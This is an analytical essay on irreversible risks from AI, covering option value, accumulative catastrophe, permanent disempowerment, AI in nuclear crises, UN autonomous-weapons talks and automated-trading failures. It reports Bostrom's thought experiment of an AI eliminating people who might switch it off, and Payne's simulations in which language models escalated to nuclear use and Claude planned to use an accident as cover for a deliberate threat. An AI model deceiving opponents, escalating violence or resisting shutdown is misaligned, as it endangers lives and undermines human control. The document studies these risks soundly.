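In the OECD chapter's main example, a government can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. It knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because the forest may contain valuable genetic information. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the government would compare the average value of each choice and pick the higher. This leaves out a third choice, which is to keep the forest for now, find out more and then decide. Clearing the forest now would permanently rule out preserving it. The argument applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility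 and a chance to learn.

It applies in the same way to handing authority to a machine. Suppose a government is considering giving an AI system the final say over a public service. There is a 0.6 probability that the system is good and the handover brings a benefit of 100, and a 0.4 probability that it is bad and the handover causes a loss of 100. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
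|---|---|---|
| Hand over now, permanently | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Hold a trial that costs 10 and reveals which kind of system it is, then decide | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | 50 |
| Hand over now, and reverse a bad handover for 15 before it does harm | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 15 | 54 |

The trial is better than an immediate permanent handover because the government goes ahead only if the system is good. But if the government can easily reverse a bad handover, it does best to start at once, even though the system is just as likely to be bad and would do just as much harm if left in place. The risk of harm therefore justifies delay only when a bad handover is hard to reverse.

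This holds even if the handover is not completely irreversible. With these numbers, the trial is the better choice as soon as reversal costs more than 25. If the trial were free, it would be the better choice whenever reversal had any cost. Similarly, Davis finds in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* that business investments that are even slightly irreversible have much in common with completely irreversible ones.

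Waiting helps only if decision-makers learn something from it. A trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether the system is good or bad, is worth 20, no more than an immediate handover, and a less accurate trial is not worth holding. This seriously limits the usefulness of trials for AI systems whose faults appear late. In the scenario of automated law enforcement, reported and real crime both fall at first, so an early trial would have made the system look good.

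Delay can also be irreversible. If there were an even chance that the opportunity would disappear during the trial, waiting would again be worth only 20. Climate policy has the same problem, as the OECD chapter notes. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but further warming may also be impossible to reverse. A country that refuses to automate its defences while a rival does so may likewise permanently lose an opportunity. In the example, a permanent refusal is worth 0, compared with 50 for the trial, because it gives up the option just as a permanent handover does.

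The value of waiting to learn more matters more in some decisions than in others. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, it justified some additional conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the compensation respondents wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. These studies include no comparable estimate for handing authority to AI.

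Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. For catastrophes, it proposes a separate principle that justifies special precautions against the worst case. The loss of a single historic building, for example, is irreversible but not catastrophic.

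### Decisive and accumulative risk

An option to wait is useful only to people who know they are about to do something irreversible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a route to catastrophe on which there may be no moment when people know this.

Most writing on existential risk from AI has assumed a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, for example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because it can use the material in their bodies. Ord makes decisiveness part of the concept of an existential catastrophe, which he takes to be "a single decisive event".

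Kasirzadeh's alternative is an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Greenhouse gases are similar in that each emission is minor, but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

A fault in one AI system spreads to others that depend on it, and the error grows as they build on the wrong output. Feedback loops can enlarge it further, for example when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Beyond some threshold, another small disturbance is enough to change the whole system abruptly. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military because trouble in one readily spreads to the others.

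A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the idea with several problems that might each be manageable alone. Its figures are assumptions. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance has become routine in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared.

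Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast society can repair it. Suppose a society begins with 100 units of spare capacity, each disruption removes three, and repairs restore two before the next one. A shock of 50 units would halve its capacity at the beginning, but would leave it with none after 50 disruptions and repairs. If repairs restored all three units each time, no damage would accumulate.

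Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but leaves open where the thresholds lie. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a society on its way to collapse could look much like one having an ordinary run of bad years. It also weakens the case for relying on option value alone, because each step may be easy to reverse when somebody takes it, so no single step seems to justify a delay. Gradual disempowerment also proceeds through many small steps, although it need not end in a collapse.

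### Three permanent endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that public debate often confuses. Two of them, *human extinction* and *irreversible civilisational collapse*, are also on Ord's list of existential catastrophes. The third is *permanent human disempowerment*, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it, though they may still be numerous, healthy and rich.

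The outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one does not establish another. A disaster that destroyed every government would leave people scattered across the world, some of whom depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain what would kill these survivors. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and a society can recover without restoring today's institutions or technology.

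People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to challenge them, change the aims or replace whoever makes them, so delegating decisions to AI is not disempowerment by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki see an existential danger only where people lose these abilities permanently. None of the military incidents of 2026 comes close to meeting this standard, since commanders could have stopped using the software at any time.

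A claim that an outcome is permanent needs an explanation of why every realistic way of reversing it would remain unavailable. A society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never will. After 150 years, an observer of Japan's turn away from firearms might have called it permanent, but Japan later took them up again.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate two parts of the total risk:

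*Existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)*

"No recovery" here means that at least one of the three endpoints occurs. The paper gives no estimates, but made-up numbers show why the last term matters. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 5% and the chance of a permanent endpoint after one is 10%, this route contributes 0.5%. If the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe is 1%, the total is 1.5%. A government that prepared only for disasters would then miss two thirds of the risk.

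### Hard cases

Applied to familiar events, the definitions often disagree.

| Case | Can anyone restore what was lost or changed? | How long do the effects last? | Is society's long-run future locked in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | No | Permanently for the person; wider effects usually fade | Rarely |
| A lost war | Not the dead; sometimes territory or self-government | Years to centuries | Sometimes |
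| A market crash | Often prices; not always firms and careers | Months to decades | Rarely |
| A new constitution | Yes, by amendment or replacement | Years to centuries | Partly, if it makes some futures much less likely |
| A dead language | Sometimes, if records and willing speakers exist | Often centuries | Rarely |
| Human extinction | No | Permanently for humanity | Yes |

A single death is irreversible in the strictest sense but almost never a lock-in. The deaths at the school in Minab left humanity's long-run prospects unchanged, but that does not make them less serious. The definitions classify outcomes only by how they last, so an argument about the long run should not treat other outcomes as minor.

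Whether a war's effects are irreversible depends a lot on exactly what was lost. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years when Germany lost the Second World War. Germany recovered, but the regime has not returned. The Aztec empire never recovered from the Spanish conquest. An accidental war that AI helped to start could resemble either case, and no one could tell which just from knowing that AI helped to start it.

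The text of a constitution is easy to change, so how long it lasts depends on how hard the rules make it to amend and on whether powerful people keep to it. The United States added a ban on alcohol to its constitution in 1919 and removed it in 1933. Some losses that seem permanent can also be reversed. Hebrew had no community of native speakers for well over a thousand years and is now the everyday language of millions. Its revival depended on surviving texts, so a lost language that nobody wrote down or recorded could not be revived this way.

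Extinction is irreversible for humanity, since nobody would be left to reverse it. But if most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space at around 50%. If these speculative estimates are right, extinction would mainly determine who inhabits the future, rather than whether anyone does. MacAskill concludes that extinction is not uniquely permanent, and that which group or set of values comes to dominate could matter in a similar way. Readers who care specifically about humanity may not be reassured.

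Lock-in can also be good. A ban on slavery that no later government would overturn would greatly narrow the range of possible futures, and most people would welcome it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention basic human rights as something worth making permanent, and add that some stability may be needed to prevent bad values from being locked in later. One objection is that earlier generations were also sure of their values, and a society that made its laws permanent in 1700 might have made slavery permanent.

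The definition of lock-in treats a rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to new arguments. The paper that proposes the definition acknowledges this, and suggests institutions that resist all changes except those made through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A ban on slavery fits this design better than most permanent rules would, because it protects the freedom of the people who would have to vote and reflect.

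## War: how AI could start or escalate a conflict

In a nuclear crisis, leaders may have only minutes to find out that a warning is false, and nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile. Premise 2, that some bad decisions will go uncorrected until it is too late, is therefore easier to defend for war than for most other fields. Premise 3 is harder to defend, because most wars end and most countries recover. AI could contribute to an unwanted war by leaving people less time to judge, setting off a chain of reactions between automated systems, or retaliating without a further human decision.

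### Less time to judge

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he said afterwards that he had never been completely sure. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm.

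Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Senior officers and political leaders would have had to act on his report, and some might have doubted it too, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But he correctly judged the alarm to be false by asking whether such an attack made sense, which designers had not built the system to do.

AI could displace this kind of thinking without anyone deciding to abolish it. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. By common estimates, a president has ten minutes or less to decide once the military has detected the launch, checked the data and reached the leadership. If AI helps a rival find and attack targets faster, a government has a reason to speed up its own response. The easiest way is to let software combine the sensor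 data and propose a conclusion. Officers then receive a finished assessment and have less time to examine it.

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October 2026 that AI is already replacing human judgment in military affairs, including in the nuclear domain (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). Geiss also warned that opaque systems raise the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation.

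Persuasion takes time as well. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had broken out, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to persuade him if events had moved ten times as fast.

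Even a small risk per alarm adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each false alarm has a 0.1% chance of causing a wrongful launch. The chance of at least one wrongful launch in 1,000 alarms is then

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

or 63%. For 100 alarms it is about 10%. The formula assumes that all alarms are equally dangerous and independent of each other. In reality an alarm is more dangerous in the middle of a crisis, and engineers can repair the fault behind one alarm before it causes the next. The example still shows why it matters if AI produces more alarms, even when people handle almost all of them well.

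The long peace between nuclear powers is only weak evidence that the risk per close call is tiny. Figures given by MacAskill and Moorhouse imply a historical average of more than one nuclear close call per decade. If there had been ten since 1945, each with a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still have had a 60% chance of avoiding nuclear war.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, described the danger of a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while trading programs reacted to each other.

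In a hypothetical case, two rivals patrol a disputed strait with autonomous boats. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing net, and the other side's software classifies the move as an attack and fires. The first boat returns fire, as its programmers intended. Coastal batteries ordered to protect the boats then hit the source of the shots, and the other side's software treats this as an attack on its territory. If each move takes two seconds and a duty officer needs five minutes to understand what is happening, the machines can make 150 moves before anyone intervenes.

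Every system in this scenario could be working as designed, because the fault lies in how the two sides' rules interact. Neither side can find that fault by testing, since each keeps its rules secret. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone when prices fall too fast, but Scharre pointed out that no one has that authority in war, so the two sides would have to agree on a pause during the fighting.

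Several things limit how far a flash war could escalate. Boats run out of ammunition, missiles take time to reach their targets, and a cautious government can let its systems return fire at sea but not attack targets on land. Fully automated escalation is easier to imagine in cyberspace, where neither side has to wait for weapons to arrive. Leaders can also decide to accept a loss, particularly when nobody has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. Automated systems could start a skirmish in seconds, but people would probably still have to decide whether to turn it into a full-scale war, and they would be deciding in anger and with poor information about who started it.

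### Automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat to strike back. An attacker who could kill the other side's leaders and cut their communications in the first few minutes might hope to escape retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to deter such an attack, and put it into service in 1985.

What is publicly known about Perimeter comes largely from former Soviet officers. By their account, it worked in this order:

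1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shaking ground.
3. The system checked whether it still had contact with the military leadership.
4. If it found explosions and no contact, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers gave the order, special rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch commands to the remaining missiles.

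Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system, argued that Perimeter made accidental war less likely. Leaders who feared losing their only chance to retaliate might launch on an uncertain warning. With Perimeter on, they could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and they died. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could hardly have deterred the Americans, but it could reassure Soviet leaders.

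In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an equivalent for the United States in an article titled *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving so little time between detection and impact that a president might have no time to decide. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions the president had made beforehand. Jack Shanahan, then the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use it.

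Perimeter was designed to act after explosions and a loss of contact, while a system built to respond before missiles land would have to act on a warning. Satellite errors like those behind Petrov's false alarm could cause a false alarm in such a system too. Requiring several signs of an attack helps only if the signs do not share a cause. If three false signals each appeared in 1% of crises and were independent, all three would coincide in one crisis in a million. But a large accidental explosion near a command centre could shake the ground, produce a flash and cut the telephone lines at once.

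North Korea has come closest to announcing automatic retaliation as policy. Its 2022 law provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The mechanisms above do not require language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but armed forces are adopting these models for analysis and planning. Researchers can test what the models recommend in an imaginary crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews two such tests from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were more aggressive than the experts.

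Payne, of King's College London, then ran a longer test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional attacks to the nuclear destruction of the enemy's cities. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the player intended. Only that player knew when this had happened.

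The results below count all 14 times each model took a side, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland and cities. At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of the games. This figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it includes every move at or above that threshold, and two of the higher moves are threats against cities rather than strikes. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars resulted from simulated accidents that escalated its chosen move, which was a final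 nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

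Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns, and in the other twelve the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six games. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games after winning all six without one. In one game GPT-5.2 built up a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. Just before time ran out, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident escalated them into a full-scale nuclear war.

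This result shows that calm behavior in one test is not enough to declare a model safe. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not have caused the change alone, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, they were told that all options had to be considered because defeat would destroy the regime.

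The rules also gave a player who wanted to win good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. Whichever side made the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down a player's forces, but the scoring did not penalize civilian deaths or ruined cities. The rules don't fully explain the escalation, though, because the models behaved so differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played both sides of a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

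The accidents are relevant to flash war. They occurred in 86% of the games, and a model whose move had gone wrong sometimes planned to exploit the impression the accident had made. Claude repeatedly noted that its accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A human leader might do the same, but during the Cuban Missile Crisis both sides had strong reasons to explain their mistakes.

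A larger experiment produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six of the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop it. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model the resulting 9,514 questions five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

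In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

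The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

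The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

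Payne recorded whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a game, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. The difference in counting therefore explains part of the gap between the results, but 28% is still far below the 64 to 86% that the models reached in Payne's games.

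The rest of the difference probably comes from how the experiments were designed. In the games, an opponent retaliated, losses accumulated and the rules declared a winner. In the benchmark, each crisis ended with one piece of advice, which had no consequences. The benchmark may therefore miss how a long confrontation makes models less restrained, and the games may exaggerate this effect. GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation.

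Neither experiment included human players, so neither can show whether AI is more warlike than the people it would advise. They also don't reproduce real command, where a leader hears several advisers, can ask for more information and knows that the deaths would be real. The most relevant missing evidence is whether a model's advice changes officers' minds, because by the test of effective authority, a reckless recommendation matters only if nobody is able and willing to reject it. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments with stronger ones. GPT-5.2's results differed with and without deadlines, which is a good reason not to guess how the newer models would behave.

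### When the effects last

The deaths in a nuclear war would be irreversible, but civilisation might still recover. Much depends on nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's weapons. But in 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Even that would leave billions alive, many of them in the southern hemisphere.

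AI could make a worst-case war more destructive by increasing the number of weapons. The explosive power in the world's arsenals grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI and robots enormously expanded industry, governments could build nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, which would make a nuclear winter much more likely. This argument depends on an industrial boom that has not happened, and on governments choosing to spend the proceeds on warheads.

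A war can also have lasting effects by making the winner dominant. Victories are usually temporary. Germany, for example, lost the First World War in 1918 but was strong enough to start another world war 21 years later. A victor with a large lead in AI might prevent such a recovery, because the AI that won the war could also improve the victor's economy and weapons faster than anyone else's. If one country became stronger than all others combined, it could act as a world government. Its victory would then be a lock-in event in the sense used above, even if the war was short and killed few people.

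The prospect of such a victory could cause a war. A country about to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance, and a leading country may attack a rival about to overtake it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give missile defence as an example. A state with an effective shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. In these cases, AI changes the balance of power, but human leaders make all the decisions to go to war.

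Irrevocable commitments are the clearest case of AI making a decision permanent. Threatening to retaliate may prevent an attack, but once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat saves nobody and may bring further destruction. An enemy may therefore doubt the threat. A state could remove the doubt by handing retaliation to a machine that nobody can switch off. According to Payne, recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

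Such a commitment works by removing the option to reconsider, which is valuable if the attack is real but disastrous if it is a false alarm. Suppose a commitment halves the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack, from 0.2% to 0.1%, but adds a 0.1% chance of retaliating against an attack that never happened. The total risk is still 0.2%, but nobody can stop the machine once the mistake becomes obvious. Perimeter did not go this far, since its operators could switch it off and people in the bunker had to give the final order.

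Commitments can also keep the peace. Two countries could program their automated forces to obey a treaty. If each could verify the other's programming, they could trust each other more than they do now. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such a treaty could be set up to last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. An expiry date would reduce that danger with little drawback if both sides expected to renew the treaty.

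### Reasons to expect restraint and recovery

Historically, societies have tended to recover from catastrophes. Japan lost most of its large cities to bombing in the Second World War, two of them to nuclear weapons, yet was one of the world's largest economies within 25 years. The Black Death killed between a third and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, but European civilisation survived. These cases are an imperfect guide, because post-war Japan had help from a rich country that the war had left intact, and a global nuclear war might leave no such country. But they show that a huge number of deaths is not enough to establish premise 3. A long-run loss also requires something that prevents recovery, such as a climate in which crops fail for years or a victor who can stop others from rebuilding.

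Governments also have strong reasons to keep machines away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have pledged in some form to keep people in control of it, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The pledges are easy to keep, since no leader is eager to hand such an important decision to a computer, and they make it harder for a general or a contractor to propose doing so.

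These pledges cover only formal authority. A president who gives the order personally has kept the promise, even if software produced the warning, ranked the options and left four minutes to choose. Outside inspectors also cannot check whether governments honor the pledges, because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret.

AI could also prevent wars that people would have started by mistake. Software that checked satellite images against radar data and the sun's position might have rejected the false alarm of 1983 before it reached Petrov. Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think, if they do not simply act sooner. Machines do not get tired or afraid, though their lack of fear may be a drawback as well as an advantage. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that the taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on a horror that models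 do not feel.

Whether AI would reduce misperception overall depends on how people respond to it as well as on how accurate it is. Suppose better software filtered out 80% of the false alarms in the earlier calculation, leaving 200 out of 1,000. If officers' behaviour did not change, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would fall from 63% to 18%. But if they trusted the improved system so much that they were five times as likely to act on each remaining alarm, the chance would still be 63%.

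In Payne's games, the models often predicted each other's moves well, and Claude's predictions were close about two thirds of the time. But the models' predictions failed at the most important moments. In one game, shortly before GPT-5.2's final attack, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat.

Rivals can also reduce the danger by talking. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China set up a system to warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security, Global Issues reports. One country could then tell the other that a drone attack was a software fault, whereas in the simulated crises the other side saw only the attack. The message would help only if there was enough time to send it and the recipient believed it.

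### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, not all of these weapons use AI, and the existing laws of war already apply to them, so an army must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. But no treaty yet defines which autonomous weapons are forbidden or how much control people must keep over the rest.

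Most countries want an agreement on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, and five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

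The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to start negotiating binding rules at once. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Critics quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) saw it as another delay, during which the weapons may become too common to regulate easily. Activists themselves say drones that choose their targets have so far appeared in only a few instances.

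The experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference. A draft from March 2026, quoted by ThePrint, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase is flexible enough to attract support, but it would let each army argue about what its own situation requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

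Even a strict treaty of this kind would not govern nuclear command, because the convention deals with conventional weapons. It would probably not cover software such as Maven either, as long as a person formally approves each target. But it could limit the armed boats and drones that might start a flash war, if the countries that build them joined. The United States, Russia and Israel are among the leading producers of these weapons, and all three voted against the call for negotiations.

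## The economy: market crashes and the loss of human bargaining power

Automated trading has already failed faster than people could follow, but markets have so far recovered. In the two best-documented cases, nobody corrected the fault before it caused large losses, which supports premise 2, but the cases count against premise 3. A slower change could be harder to reverse. If AI takes over most paid work, people may lose the bargaining power that makes companies and governments serve them, without a crash to prompt people to fix the problem.

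### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down because of worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then rebounded about as fast. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that they had found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a mistyped order.

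A large investor was selling E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. According to the CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), its software had to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

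Under this rule, busier trading made the program sell faster. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program kept selling even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

The fall spread to individual shares. As ordinary buyers withdrew, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only to satisfy a rule and never expect to trade at. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, but some of the others sold for a penny.

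At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, but investors who had sold at a 40% loss had to accept it.

A pause can backfire if it covers only one of the places where a share trades. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares that afternoon. Critics said this made things worse by sending orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers, while others thought it had helped. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers that pause trading in a single share on every exchange at once.

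### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software error nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. Its order-sending program still contained a function that Knight no longer meant to use, and a 2005 code change had left that function unable to detect when an order was complete. In July 2012 staff installed new code incorrectly, which caused some orders to trigger the old function. SEC (2013) found that the program sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

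When it stopped, Knight had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Like the operator Wiener described, Knight's staff could switch the system off but had no signal that they should.

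Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear most of the loss. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with another trading firm, Getco. Knight never regained its independence, although the market recovered.

Recovery in 2010 depended on exchanges that could stop trading, had a record of every trade and had the right to cancel trades. In 2012 it depended on other firms healthy enough to buy Knight's unwanted shares and put new money into the company. If a failure made most large firms insolvent at once, no firms could rescue them this way, and pausing trading would not make them solvent. The 2008 banking crisis came much closer to this, and governments had to provide the money.

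Fixed rules caused both failures, so the failures are an imperfect guide to how AI agents would trade. A capable agent might notice an absurd price that the 2010 selling program ignored. But if many firms used the same few models, their agents might all withdraw from a market at the same time.

### Pricing algorithms and markets of AI agents

Markets can also fail without a crash. Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on high prices, but pricing algorithms may arrive at high prices without any agreement.

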